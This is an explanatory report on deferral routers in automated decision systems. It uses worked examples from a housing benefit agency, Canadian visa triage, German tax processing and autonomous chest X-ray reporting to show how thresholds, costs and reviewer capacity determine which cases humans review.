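# Who decides when an AI system chooses which cases humans see?

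## What is a deferral router, and what does it decide?

A deferral router is the part of an automated decision system that determines, for each case, whether the machine's answer stands or a person decides. Immigration departments, tax offices and social networks use routers because they receive more cases than their staff can read. A router may be a few conditions that officials wrote down, or a statistical model that engineers trained on past cases. Either way, it selects the files for human review before anyone has opened them.

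### One agency, 100,000 applications

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 applications a year for a housing benefit. A model gives each application a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the applicant qualifies. The system grants the benefit if the score is 0.90 or higher and refuses it if the score is 0.10 or lower. A caseworker decides the rest. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes the same scheme for yes-or-no decisions in general, with two cutoffs on a single score. When a score falls between the cutoffs, the machine outputs PASS and someone else decides.

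The router is the rule that compares the score with the cutoffs. A threshold is a cutoff at which a case passes from machine to human. At both of this agency's cutoffs, the model's estimated chance of being right is 90%, so the staff can speak of a single threshold of 90% confidence. The system's coverage is the share of all cases that the machine settles without a human. If 80,000 of 100,000 applications clear the threshold, coverage is 80% and the deferral rate is 20%. The 20,000 applications that go to caseworkers are the referred cases, and the caseworkers who decide them are the reviewers. The other 80,000 are unseen cases, for which the letter goes out without anyone having looked at the file.

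Much depends on whether the model's confidence scores are accurate. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a guide for EU institutions, defines a confidence score as a statistical measure of how certain or reliable a model's output is, often given as a percentage. But a model can report 90% and be right far less often. Its scores are calibrated if they match how often it is right, so that nine in ten of the cases scored 90% are right. If the agency's model has an average confidence of 97% across the unseen cases and its scores are calibrated, 2,400 of those 80,000 applicants get a wrong answer. If the model is overconfident and right only 94% of the time, 4,800 do. Coverage is 80% either way, and the caseworkers would notice no difference because they never open the files containing the extra errors.

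Coverage is also an average, so it can hide large differences between groups. It might be 95% for salaried applicants with tidy records and 40% for the self-employed. *Is That Your Final Decision?*, a legal analysis of multi-stage decision processes, points out that a process with generally adequate human involvement may still automate the decision for some subset of people.

Working systems differ from the sketch in two ways. First, the machine may be allowed to give only one kind of answer. Canada's immigration department (IRCC) began using models to sort visitor visa applications from China and India in 2018 and added a model for all other countries in 2022, according to its *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026). The models approve eligibility in straightforward applications and send the rest to officers. They never refuse one, so there is an upper cutoff but no lower one.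 *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the department's impact assessment of this system and an outside peer review. The model is a decision tree, a branching series of tests on the application, and the officers who receive the files do not learn the rules used to sort them.

Sometimes only part of a case goes unseen by humans. A Canadian officer still checks every visa application for admissibility (for example, whether a criminal record bars the person from the country) and makes the final decision. Only the eligibility question goes unseen, and the officer may reopen it if something turns up. The Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department* also lists a tool that approves eligibility and admissibility and gives the final approval on some electronic travel authorization applications, so those cases go entirely unseen.

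A router does not need AI or high coverage. In the German state of Baden-Württemberg, tax offices processed 18% of cases fully automatically in 2025, because a risk management system had found no reason for an official to handle them. The finance ministry said the system uses no AI, in a reply to opposition deputies who had understood the finance minister to say that AI was doing this work (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, *Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Steuerverwaltung*, 2026).

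### Three arrangements called "human in the loop"

The phrase "human in the loop", which defenders of automated decisions often use, is close to useless without further detail. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that computer scientists apply it even to annotators who label training examples. Among systems that decide real cases, it covers at least three arrangements.

Under **case-by-case approval**, all 100,000 files reach a caseworker, each with the model's recommendation attached, and the caseworker accepts or rejects it. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of systems that combine human and machine decisions, calls this human overseeing. The danger is that people approve whatever the machine recommends. In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using a tool that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision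 on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool, according to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The EDPS regards a process as equivalent to an automated one if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it.

In referral, a router assigns each case either to the machine or to a person, and only one of them decides it. Punzi and colleagues call this family "learn to abstain" and the router an orchestrator. Their running example is a social network that checks messages for hate speech. A moderator who approves case by case sees each message along with the machine's verdict, but under referral she sees only the messages the orchestrator sends her and has no occasion to learn about the rest.

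In **monitoring**, a person watches a running system and can step in. The EDPS uses "human oversight" in this sense, to mean that at least one operator monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. Its checklist adds the authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) describes a similar, older engineering usage, in which the human in the loop is an operator who handles supervision, exceptions and maintenance.

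Monitoring and referral are easy to confuse because in both, most cases go by without a human decision. They differ in who chooses what the human looks at. An operator who monitors can, at least in principle, look wherever she likes, while a reviewer gets the cases the router sends. From here on, this report discusses referral.

According to the EDPS, people often wrongly assume that automated systems will hand unusual cases to a human. A system may register high uncertainty and still decide the case if nobody has built a way to hand it over. The EDPS would like a welfare system to alert an official when, for example, income records conflict with the income an applicant declared, or when someone is in hardship but has no documents to prove it. In the housing agency, an applicant in undocumented hardship reaches a caseworker only if her score is between 0.10 and 0.90. A model trained on few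 such cases may well score her at 0.05, and the system would then refuse her without a caseworker's review.

### Deferral and selection for scrutiny

Routers also differ in what happens to the cases no human sees. In deferral, those cases get the machine's answer, such as a grant or a refusal. In selection for scrutiny, the machine picks people for human investigation or action, and everyone else gets a default outcome, usually that nothing happens.

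The visa models used by Canada's immigration department (IRCC) are a form of deferral. Since 2023, it has also run a tool that looks for risk patterns in past files where officers had confirmed misuse, such as the use of fraudulent documents. The department uses those patterns to choose which incoming applications to verify further. IRCC says the officers who decide individual applications do not receive the tool's outputs directly.

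Mistakes in deferral and mistakes in selection for scrutiny harm different people. When the housing agency's system wrongly refuses an application that no official has seen, the applicant bears the loss. When it wrongly grants one, the public does. In selection for scrutiny, a mistake typically harms an honest applicant the system picked, who must now produce more documents, wait longer and answer to suspicion. The honest people it passed over lose nothing. Human review therefore protects applicants in deferral but is often a burden on them in scrutiny. The popular remedy of sending more cases to people spares some benefit applicants a machine's refusal, but it also exposes more innocent visa applicants to investigation.

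This tendency has exceptions. In another task from Punzi and colleagues' example, a social network searches its messages for users at high risk of self-harm. The users it picks out get help, and the default harms any user the system misses.

A system that can only approve cases or defer them to a human is another kind of exception. The Canadian visa models work this way, so a mistake that no officer sees favours the applicant, and any burden falls on the people whose files go to an officer for full assessment. Das and colleagues collected online forum posts in which visa applicants described how waiting affected them. One wrote that the processing time had gone from around 210 days to over 390, and another was trying to get her parents into the country before her baby was due. The posts are good evidence of the harm delay does, but they don't show that the router caused it, because the applicants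 could not see how the department had sorted their files.

Germany's system for processing tax returns has features of both kinds. A machine assesses the returns that no official sees, which makes the arrangement deferral. But *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation* describes a risk system designed to detect cases that suggest tax evasion. Officials must check those cases by hand, so referral means scrutiny for the taxpayer. The authorities keep the technical details of the system secret.

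### Where the idea comes from

Offices divided work this way long before they had computers. Under management by exception, subordinates handle cases within set limits and pass the rest upward. Engineers then applied similar thinking to automated machinery. Thomas Sheridan used the term "human supervisory control" for the work of operators who program a computer from time to time while it runs the process.

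Mathematical work on deferral began in 1970, when C. K. Chow analysed the reject option, which lets a classifier decline to answer, and worked out how the classifier's error rate trades off against its rejection rate. Chow's analysis and most later work ignored who would receive the rejected case. Madras and colleagues objected to this. If a melanoma model is bad at recognising the non-pigmented kind, but the doctor who would take over is worse at it, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. They proposed learning to defer, in which developers train the router, often together with the model, on data about when the model and the human are each right. The field grew quickly, and by 2024 Punzi and colleagues had selected 53 papers on learning to defer for their survey, compared with 37 on learning to reject.

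### Meaningful human control

The standard for judging all this is meaningful human control, the requirement that people keep enough control over a system to be responsible for what it does. The term comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. According to Liu and Xu's *Human-controllable AI* (2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced it in a 2013 report on British weapon systems, and by 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations talks. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a theory with two conditions: tracking, which concerns the reasons a system responds to, and tracing, which concerns the people its outcomes lead back to.

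There is still no agreed definition, and the weapons debate has not produced a treaty. On 18 November 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross warned states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act now to preserve human control over the use of force. That same week, the 128 parties to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons met in Geneva but failed to agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026).

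The housing agency has a less obvious version of the same problem. Its director chose the 90% threshold and its engineers chose the training data. The caseworkers have full authority over 20,000 files and none over the other 80,000. The director's choice of 90% may have settled more than anything a caseworker later does with a referred file. It is also an open question whether officials control what happened to an applicant whom the system refused at a score of 0.07, or only the rule that led to her refusal. No official has read her file or knows her name, but officials chose the threshold, approved the model and could change both tomorrow.

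## How does a learned router choose which cases people see?

For each case, a router compares the cost of letting the machine answer with the cost of asking a person. The rules engineers have derived since Chow's work differ mainly in what counts as the cost of asking.

### Chow's rule

Let a wrong answer from the machine cost 1 and a referral cost d, where d is some fraction of 1. Let p be the probability that the model assigns to its own best answer. If the machine answers, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is 1 − p. A referral costs d whatever happens. The router should therefore refer the case when

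1 − p > d

For a yes-or-no question, this one number sets both cutoffs, at d and 1 − d. The housing agency's cutoffs of 0.10 and 0.90 correspond to d = 0.1.

The rule depends only on which side of a cutoff a case falls. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), d is 0.2, so the machine answers yes whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. If scores far from the cutoff are somewhat wrong, the same cases still go to people, but the number of errors the agency should expect among the unseen cases changes.

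Anyone who knows the cutoff can also use the rule in reverse to work out the relative costs it implies. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that, if the scores are calibrated, the best cutoff is 1 minus the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. A 90% cutoff therefore treats one machine error as being as bad as ten reviews, a 98% cutoff as bad as fifty, and a 99% cutoff as bad as a hundred. Raising the cutoff from 98% to 99% doubles the weight the agency gives an error relative to a review.

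All of this assumes that reviewers never err. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) drops that assumption. If the machine is right with probability q, a review costs c, an error costs L and a reviewer still gets a share r of cases wrong, then review pays only when

q < 1 − r − c/L

If reviewers get 1% of cases wrong, c/L must be 0.01, so the 98% cutoff now treats an error as being as bad as a hundred reviews. At a 2% reviewer error rate, c/L must be 0, so the cutoff makes sense only if reviews are free. At 5%, no set of costs can justify the cutoff, because the router would, for example, send a case that the machine gets right 96% of the time to a reviewer who gets it right 95% of the time.

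Researchers often leave reviewer error out on purpose. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) assumes perfect reviewers to isolate the effects of the threshold, the scores and the review budget. That is reasonable in a theoretical study, but an agency that uses the formula is also assuming that its own reviewers make no mistakes.

### Where the costs come from

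Someone has to supply the costs of a review and of an error. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, shows how a company might do this. The researchers priced a review at the moderators' time multiplied by their hourly pay, and an error at the business the company would lose when customers left over mistakes it had failed to catch. By these estimates, a review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error.

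By Chow's rule, that ratio puts the confidence cutoff at 36%. The machine's answer would stand even when it was more likely to be wrong than right, because paying moderators is expensive relative to losing the customers a mistake drives away. The calculation assigns no cost to wronging a user who stays on the platform. The researchers report that varying the ratio didn't change how their methods ranked against each other, but it would change which cases went to a human.

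Sometimes nobody supplies the costs. Companies increasingly let a language model decide when to escalate a case to a person, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju studied how eight such models decide. They gave each model a task, such as predicting whether a lender approved a loan, and told it how accurate a simple prediction rule was in cases of that kind. The model made its prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. They used these choices to estimate the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time.

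The estimates ran from 53% to over 100% and varied widely even between models from one company. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was at 53%, which implies that an error is about as bad as two reviews, while GPT-5-nano was at 91%, which implies that an error is about as bad as eleven. For two models, the fitted line was still above half at perfect accuracy, so no finite cost ratio describes them.

Telling a model the costs did not reliably improve its choices about when to escalate. Telling Qwen3.5-9B that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating raised its share of cost-minimising choices only from 62.0% to 63.9%. Adding extended reasoning raised it to 78.8%. Training on worked examples that calculated the expected cost brought it to 100%, as long as the model was also told the accuracy. A company that skips this work uses the threshold that came with the model, which no one at the company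 chose.

### Setting an error rate or a coverage instead

A director who dislikes assigning a numerical weight to errors can instead cap the error rate among the cases the machine settles and maximize coverage, or fix coverage and minimize errors. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as an explicit referral cost, in which the machine settles cases whose expected loss falls below a cutoff and passes on those above it. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), Chow derived the best rule for both a fixed cost and a capped referral rate in 1957.

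Once the director fixes one of these numbers, the data determine the others. Which one she fixes matters when the data change. Suppose a recession brings in many more applications with complicated incomes. If she fixed the cutoff, more files go to the caseworkers. If she fixed coverage at 80%, the caseworkers get the same share as before, and the machine settles cases it would have referred a year earlier.

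### Learning to defer

Learning to defer replaces Chow's d, which is the same for every case, with a penalty that depends on how well the human would do on that case. Madras and colleagues prove that learning to defer reduces to the older problem when the human's expected loss is the same for every case.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the version that is easiest to read. Each training record holds a case x, the right answer y and the answer m that a human gave. Engineers train two functions on these records. The model h gives an answer, and the rejector r (the router) outputs 0 to let that answer stand or 1 to refer the case. The system loss is

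L(h, r) = average of [ (1 − r) × 1{h ≠ y} + r × (1{m ≠ y} + c) ]

1{h ≠ y} equals 1 if the model's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and 1{m ≠ y} does the same for the human. c is an optional penalty for asking the human, which can differ from case to case. The loss counts the model's mistakes only on the cases it keeps and the human's mistakes only on the cases it refers, plus any penalty for asking.

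The rule that minimises this loss compares two probabilities. Refer the case when

P(human right, given x) − c ≥ P(model right, given x)

To see the rule at work, suppose the housing agency's 100,000 applications fall into five kinds:

| Kind of application | Number | Machine right | Caseworker right | Gain from review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute over who lives in the household | 5,000 | 60% | 90% | 30 points |
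| Recent change of job | 5,000 | 80% | 92% | 12 points |
| Income earned abroad | 10,000 | 70% | 62% | −8 points |
| Tenancy for part of the year | 20,000 | 94% | 98% | 4 points |
| Steady job and tenancy | 60,000 | 98% | 98.5% | 0.5 points |

The 90% confidence cutoff sends caseworkers the first three kinds of file, 20,000 in all. Half of these come from people with income earned abroad. The model is unsure about these applicants, but caseworkers misread foreign payslips and are less accurate than the model. A router that follows the optimal rule therefore leaves all 10,000 files with the model. It sends the part-year tenancies to caseworkers, even though the model is 94% accurate on them, as long as the penalty for asking them is less than 4 points.

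An applicant with foreign income might well object that no person will look at her file. The machine is wrong about people like her three times in ten, but the router leaves her case to it because a caseworker would be wrong nearly four times in ten. She is better off by the measure of the loss function, which counts only right and wrong answers. It gives no value to a chance to explain her payslips to someone, if she wanted one, unless the agency adds that to the formula.

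### Training the model and the router together

Training the model and the router together can give more accurate results than training the model first and adding the router afterwards. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with data containing two groups of cases, where the human handles the larger group perfectly and the model can only separate answers with a straight line. If the model is first trained on all the cases, the line is a compromise that fits neither group well. Joint training can instead fit the line to the smaller group, because the router will send the larger group to the human. In similar simulations, Mozannar and Sontag's method was on average 6.39 percentage points more accurate than separate training.

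However, a model that has specialised in the cases it keeps may be useless on the ones it refers. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, point out that such a model cannot advise the reviewers, since it never learned their cases. Specialisation also makes the system brittle. If an online shop's fraud analysts are suddenly unavailable, the model has to decide purchases it was trained to ignore. For the same reason, a director who raises coverage after training may give the model the cases it handles worst.

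### Why engineers train on a substitute

Engineers minimise a surrogate loss, a smoother function that stands in for the system loss, because the system loss is hard to minimise directly. Training usually works by adjusting a model's internal numbers slightly in whichever direction reduces the loss. The system loss counts mistakes, so a slight adjustment usually changes no answer and leaves the count unchanged, with no sign of which direction would reduce it. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) describe direct minimisation as intractable for most kinds of model in use.

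Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate loss treats "refer" as one more possible answer, and the model divides a total probability of 100% among all the answers. For each training record, the loss falls as the model puts a larger share on the right answer. If the human got that case right, the loss also falls as the model puts a larger share on "refer". After training, the system chooses the option with the largest share.

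A surrogate is consistent if minimising it leads to the same decisions as minimising the real loss, given unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any rule. For the applicants with foreign income, the model's best answer is right with probability 0.70, the other answer with probability 0.30, and the human with probability 0.62. At the surrogate's minimum, each option's share is its probability divided by the sum of all three, 1.62. The best answer therefore gets 43%, the other answer 19% and "refer" 38%. Because the best answer has the largest share, the case is not referred, as the optimal rule requires.

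Training with an inconsistent surrogate loss can produce a system that never defers to a person. This happened in one image-recognition test, where Mozannar and Sontag used their own implementation of Madras and colleagues' loss. The model's loss on the training images fell towards zero while the human's did not change, so training favoured keeping every case.

Still, consistency is a modest guarantee, because it assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent every rule, and no agency has either. Researchers have proved further guarantees for restricted families of models. For example, if the family contains a system that makes no errors, minimising the surrogate will find one, though few agencies have such a family. Mao and colleagues extend this result to several experts. In practice, a trained router only approximates the optimal rule and can miss the coverage its designers intended.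 A consistent surrogate also leads to the decisions that minimise the loss the designers specified, even if they chose that loss poorly.

### When there are only so many reviewers

If there were no penalty for asking a caseworker, the optimal rule for learning to defer might refer 90,000 of the agency's 100,000 applications, because caseworkers do at least slightly better than the model on every kind of application but one. The agency can review only 20,000. Leitão and colleagues criticise standard learning to defer for considering each case alone when all the cases share the same staff. They use the example of online fraud detection, where people may see about 5% of purchases.

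Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, derive the best rule for a fixed model and a cap on referrals. The expected gain from human review of a case is the model's expected loss minus the human's. The rule refers a case when this gain exceeds a threshold t, which the cap determines. With no cap, t is zero. In practice, this means ranking cases by gain and referring from the top until the cap is reached or no remaining case has a positive gain.

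With capacity for 20,000 reviews, the agency's router refers every household dispute, every recent change of job and 10,000 of the 20,000 part-year tenancies. The system as a whole then makes 5,900 errors. With the 90% confidence cutoff and the same number of caseworkers, it makes 7,100, because the caseworkers spend half their time on files that the machine handles better.

The part-year applicants in this example all have the same expected gain, so the ranking cannot separate them. The rule that Franc and colleagues derive for a fixed coverage breaks such ties at random, so chance could decide which of two tenants with the same expected gain gets a caseworker.

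The last case referred also reveals a price. The gain there is 4 percentage points, so one more review would prevent 0.04 errors on average, and preventing one error would take 25 more reviews. By stopping at 20,000, the agency has declined to pay that. The price depends heavily on where it stops:

| Reviews a year | Coverage | Gain on the last case referred | Further reviews needed to prevent one error |
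|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 92% | 12 points | about 8 |
| 20,000 | 80% | 4 points | 25 |
| 40,000 | 60% | 0.5 points | 200 |

A director who sets coverage at 92% is therefore forgoing extra reviews that would prevent about one error for every eight cases reviewed. She may never have thought about it that way, and may have started from the number of desks in the office. If she was free to hire more caseworkers, the trade-off reflects her own judgement of what preventing an error is worth. If a finance ministry fixed her budget, the ministry bears much of the responsibility for the trade-off.

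Ranking cases by expected gain still treats every error as equally bad and every review as equally useful. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that review priority should also depend on how much harm an error does, whether the reviewer can do anything about it, and what the review costs. On the paper's benchmark, when reviewers could check 20% of outputs, ranking by review value and ranking by risk alone reduced exposure to wrong answers by nearly the same amount. The two rankings caught different errors, but that difference depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which errors a reviewer can fix.

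### Thresholds that move with the queue

So far the agency's capacity has been an annual total, but real applications arrive unevenly and wait in a queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) models a system in which a language model answers queries with help from a limited pool of experts, who are assumed to be always right. The paper's best rule refers a query when the expected loss from a machine error exceeds the marginal loss from deferral, which includes the expert's time and the extra waiting that the query is expected to cause for the rest of the queue.

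The threshold therefore changes with the backlog. If two identical applications arrive a week apart, the router might send the first to a caseworker and let the machine decide the second because the office has become busier. When the queue is full, the router cannot refer any case, however doubtful the machine's answer. Officials set the penalty for each day a case waits, but they don't pick the threshold for a given afternoon, which follows from that penalty and the length of the queue.

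*Queue & AI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a reviewer who decides how long to spend checking an AI draft. She should weigh the benefit of a little more checking against the extra waiting it causes for other tasks. Long hours may also make reviewers less accurate, which would reduce the benefit of referring cases to them. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) builds this into the router by letting human accuracy vary with workload. It also keeps the share of cases referred between a lower and an upper limit.

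### What people choose and what the system estimates

The formulas mix value judgements with measurements. For the housing agency, they divide roughly as follows:

| Quantity | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Cost of a wrong refusal and of a wrong grant | Officials choose it |
| Cost of a review | The agency measures staff time, and officials choose a price for applicants' waiting |
| Number of reviews, or coverage | Officials or their funders choose it |
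| What counts as the right answer | Officials and engineers choose it when they pick the training labels |
| Model's chance of being right on a case | The system estimates it from past cases |
| Caseworker's chance of being right on a case | The system estimates it from past caseworker decisions |
| Cutoff on the gain from review | It follows from the other quantities |

Changing the first row can change which applicants a person reviews, even if the model stays the same. The agency's cutoffs of 0.10 and 0.90 treat a wrong refusal and a wrong grant as equally bad. Suppose officials decide that a wrong refusal is as bad as fifty reviews and a wrong grant as bad as ten. If reviewers make no mistakes, the system should still grant at 0.90 but refuse only below 0.02. The applicant whom the system refused at 0.07 and the applicant in undocumented hardship who scored 0.05 would then both reach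 a caseworker.

Labels get less attention than costs, but they can matter as much. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju count an answer as correct if it matches the recorded human decision, so a correct loan prediction is whatever the lender did. This suits their study of whether a model knows when to ask. But an agency that trained its router on such labels would be treating its caseworkers' decisions as always correct, and if asking them had no cost, the optimal rule would refer every case. An appeal ruling or an independent audit would make a better label, but the agency would have one for far fewer cases.

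Engineers make some of these choices while tuning the router. Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate has an optional weight that encourages or discourages referral. They suggest optimising it like any other setting, and in one experiment they searched for the best value on held-out data. An engineer who does the same at the agency changes which applicants see a caseworker, possibly without anyone telling the director that this is a policy decision.

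The first difficulty with the estimates is the data, because learning to defer in its standard form needs a human answer for every training case. Leitão and colleagues point out that fraud analysts review the purchases on which an earlier model was least confident, not a random sample, so their record is weak evidence of how they would do on the rest. If the shop declines a purchase, nobody learns whether it would have turned out to be fraudulent. The housing agency has a similar gap if it learns of a wrong refusal only when the applicant appeals.

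A router that learns while in use can widen the gap. In the setting that Saketos and colleagues study, the router gets feedback on whether the machine was right only when an expert reviews the query. If the machine happens to get a few early queries of some kind right, the router could overestimate its accuracy on that kind, stop referring those queries to experts, and so never get the evidence needed to correct the estimate. Their algorithm guards against this by using a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the machine's accuracy, which sends more queries to experts while data are scarce.

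Checking the estimates takes a lot of human work too. Suppose the agency wants to be 95% confident that the machine gets fewer than one in a thousand of some group of cases wrong. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* calculates that auditors must check about 2,995 independent cases, even if they find no errors. To audit unseen cases, people have to review files that the router would not have sent them.

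Errors in the model's confidence scores change the effective threshold, just as a decision by the director would. If the scores run one point too high, a 98% cutoff works like a 97% one, which implies that avoiding one error is worth about 33 reviews instead of 50. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found overconfidence in 201 of the 304 combinations of model and condition they tested, and many of the gaps were far larger than one point.

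### When the human holds information the model lacks

Even with perfect estimates of every quantity, deferral is limited because it uses either the machine's answer or the human's instead of combining what they know. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which this reduces accuracy. There are four possible answers, and the right one depends on two facts, each of which can be 0 or 1. The machine sees only the first fact, and the human sees only the second. Either fact alone narrows the four answers to two, so the machine and the human are each right half the time.

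No router can improve on that, because the chance of a right answer is one half whichever way it sends a case. But a system that used both facts together would be right every time. Pugnana and colleagues call their alternative learning to ask. The router decides when to consult the expert, and the expert's contribution, such as a test result or a written report, goes into a second model that has both sets of information. They show that the best rule under a limited budget has the familiar form of ranking the cases by how much the second model is expected to improve on the first, then asking about those at the top.

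How far the example applies depends on what reviewers can see. The housing agency's caseworkers get the whole file, so they could combine the facts the machine uses with whatever they learn by phoning the applicant. Mozannar and Sontag's framework allows for this, since the human may have information the model lacks. The problem is more serious when the machine relies on information that a person cannot easily use. Pugnana and colleagues give the example of a hospital where the machine analyzes complex patterns in a patient's vital signs and the doctor hears the patient's history.

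Learning to ask may produce better answers, but a caseworker no longer decides the cases she receives, as she does under deferral. Instead, she supplies information and a model decides. If an agency used learning to ask throughout, people would decide none of its cases.

Under either method, the router has to choose cases before a person has looked at them, using only the data available to the machine. Suppose one in a hundred applicants with a certain kind of file is in hardship that no document records. The router can estimate the average gain from reviewing files of that kind, but it cannot identify which applicant would have explained her situation if a caseworker had called.

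## How much turns on where the threshold is set?

Moving a threshold only changes who decides the cases near it. An invented example with round numbers shows how many errors this can add or remove.

### Five confidence bands

Suppose an office sorts 100,000 yes-or-no cases into five bands of 20,000 by the model's confidence. From the most confident band to the least, the model gets 0.5%, 1%, 3%, 8% and 20% of cases wrong. Human reviewers get 5% wrong in every band. The office refers cases to reviewers starting with the least confident band, and has to decide how many bands to refer.

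| Bands referred | Coverage | Machine's errors | Reviewers' errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6,500 | 0 | 6,500 |
| One | 80% | 2,500 | 1,000 | 3,500 |
| Two | 60% | 900 | 2,000 | 2,900 |
| Three | 40% | 300 | 3,000 | 3,300 |
| Four | 20% | 100 | 4,000 | 4,100 |
| Five | 0% | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

With the same model and the same reviewers, the total number of errors ranges from 2,900 to 6,500 depending on the threshold. Referring a band of cases to reviewers reduces errors if the model's error rate in that band is above 5% and increases them if it is below.

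Suppose the office refers one band of cases to reviewers, and its director can either refer a second band or train the reviewers to be right 96% of the time instead of 95%. Referring the second band gives reviewers another 20,000 cases to decide and removes 600 errors. The training removes only 200, because it affects only the 20,000 cases that reviewers already see. To remove 600, it would have to raise their accuracy to 98%.

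The move also affects many more people than the figure of 600 suggests. In the second band, the model would have made 1,600 errors, and the reviewers make 1,000. If their errors are unrelated, 1,520 people get a right answer where the model would have been wrong, and 920 get a wrong answer where the model would have been right. The move therefore changes the outcome for 2,440 people, and 920 of them are worse off even though there are fewer errors overall.

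The comparison favors the threshold in one respect, because moving it doubles the number of reviews. The office could instead use the extra 20,000 reviews for a second reading of the cases it already refers. If that cut the reviewers' error rate from 5% to 2%, it would remove 600 errors, as many as moving the threshold would.

Small changes to the assumptions can reverse the result. The benefit of moving the threshold depends on how accurate reviewers are in the second band, where the model is wrong 8% of the time. If reviewers were wrong 7% of the time everywhere, moving the threshold would remove 200 errors, the same number as improving their accuracy by one percentage point. If they were wrong 8% of the time, moving it would remove none. The extra workload could also cancel the benefit. If doubling the caseload lowered reviewers' accuracy on all 40,000 cases from 95% to 93.5%, the total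 number of errors would return to 3,500.

The effect of moving the threshold also depends on where it starts. Moving it prevents more errors than improving the reviewers does only while it is badly set. An office that already refers two bands would add 400 errors by referring a third, whereas a one-point improvement in its reviewers would remove 400.

*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar result with real data, using photographs of the back of the eye that doctors use to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, a leading cause of blindness. Individual doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the algorithm about 4%, so a hospital that looked only at averages would have automated everything. Dividing the images between the doctors and the algorithm lowered the error rate to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on about 40% of the images and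 did much worse than average on a small number.

Part of that gain came from using the time automation freed to have more doctors read the difficult images. Raghu and colleagues therefore measured the combined benefit of routing and extra human effort. They also point out that the algorithm makes no errors on a large set of images, so a hospital could do well to automate those even if it counted a machine's error as far worse than a doctor's.

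### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

Many chest X-rays show nothing that matters, and software could report some of them as normal without a radiologist. One such product, made by Oxipit, has European approval, according to *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026), although British rules still require a human to sign off every report. The threshold in this work is usually a target for sensitivity, the share of abnormal X-rays that the software catches and passes to a radiologist.

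A Danish study from 2024, *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, tried several targets on films from 1,961 patients at four hospitals. Two chest radiologists had labelled 1,231 films remarkable and 730 unremarkable. The study reports the number of unremarkable films cleared, and the other two columns are calculated from its figures.

| Sensitivity target | Unremarkable films cleared | Remarkable films missed | Share of all films cleared |
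|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 | about 1 | 9% |
| 99.0% | 344 | about 12 | 18% |
| 98.0% | 385 | about 25 | 21% |

Lowering the setting from 99.9% to 99.0% doubles the share of films that no radiologist reads, and clears about 15 more unremarkable films for each additional abnormal film missed. Lowering it again to 98.0% clears only about three more for each additional miss. A hospital manager who looks only at the percentages could easily mistake the second reduction for a minor change.

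RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), a press release from the society that published the study, describes two patients whose X-ray findings the software caught at the 99.9% and 99.0% settings but missed at 98.0%. A 67-year-old woman had a tumour that looked like a pleural plaque, a thickening of the lung's lining. The radiologist reported it and sent her for a CT scan. A 64-year-old man had a catheter that may have entered the wrong vein, which the original radiology report missed.

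A count of misses doesn't show how serious they are. When the researchers set the software to the radiologists' sensitivity of 87.2%, it missed as many remarkable films as the radiologists did, but 27 of its misses were critical, compared with 14 of theirs. The study's lead author, Louis Plesner, thinks this is because radiologists take the patient's clinical situation into account and the software does not. At a sensitivity of 95.4% or more, the software made no more critical misses than the radiologists. The five-band example treats all errors as equal, which would have favoured the software on these films.

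Coverage also depends on how the developers define "normal". *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, an earlier study of 1,529 patients by Plesner, Müller and colleagues, found that software with a sensitivity of 99.1% could report 7.8% of all films. The software in the 2024 study cleared more than twice that share at almost the same sensitivity. It was set up differently, but the definition of normal had also changed. The earlier study counted a film as normal only if it had no abnormality, while the later one also accepted films with minor findings from a predefined list. Nash and colleagues say there is no clear consensus on the definition and want professional bodies or regulators to settle it before hospitals use such systems.

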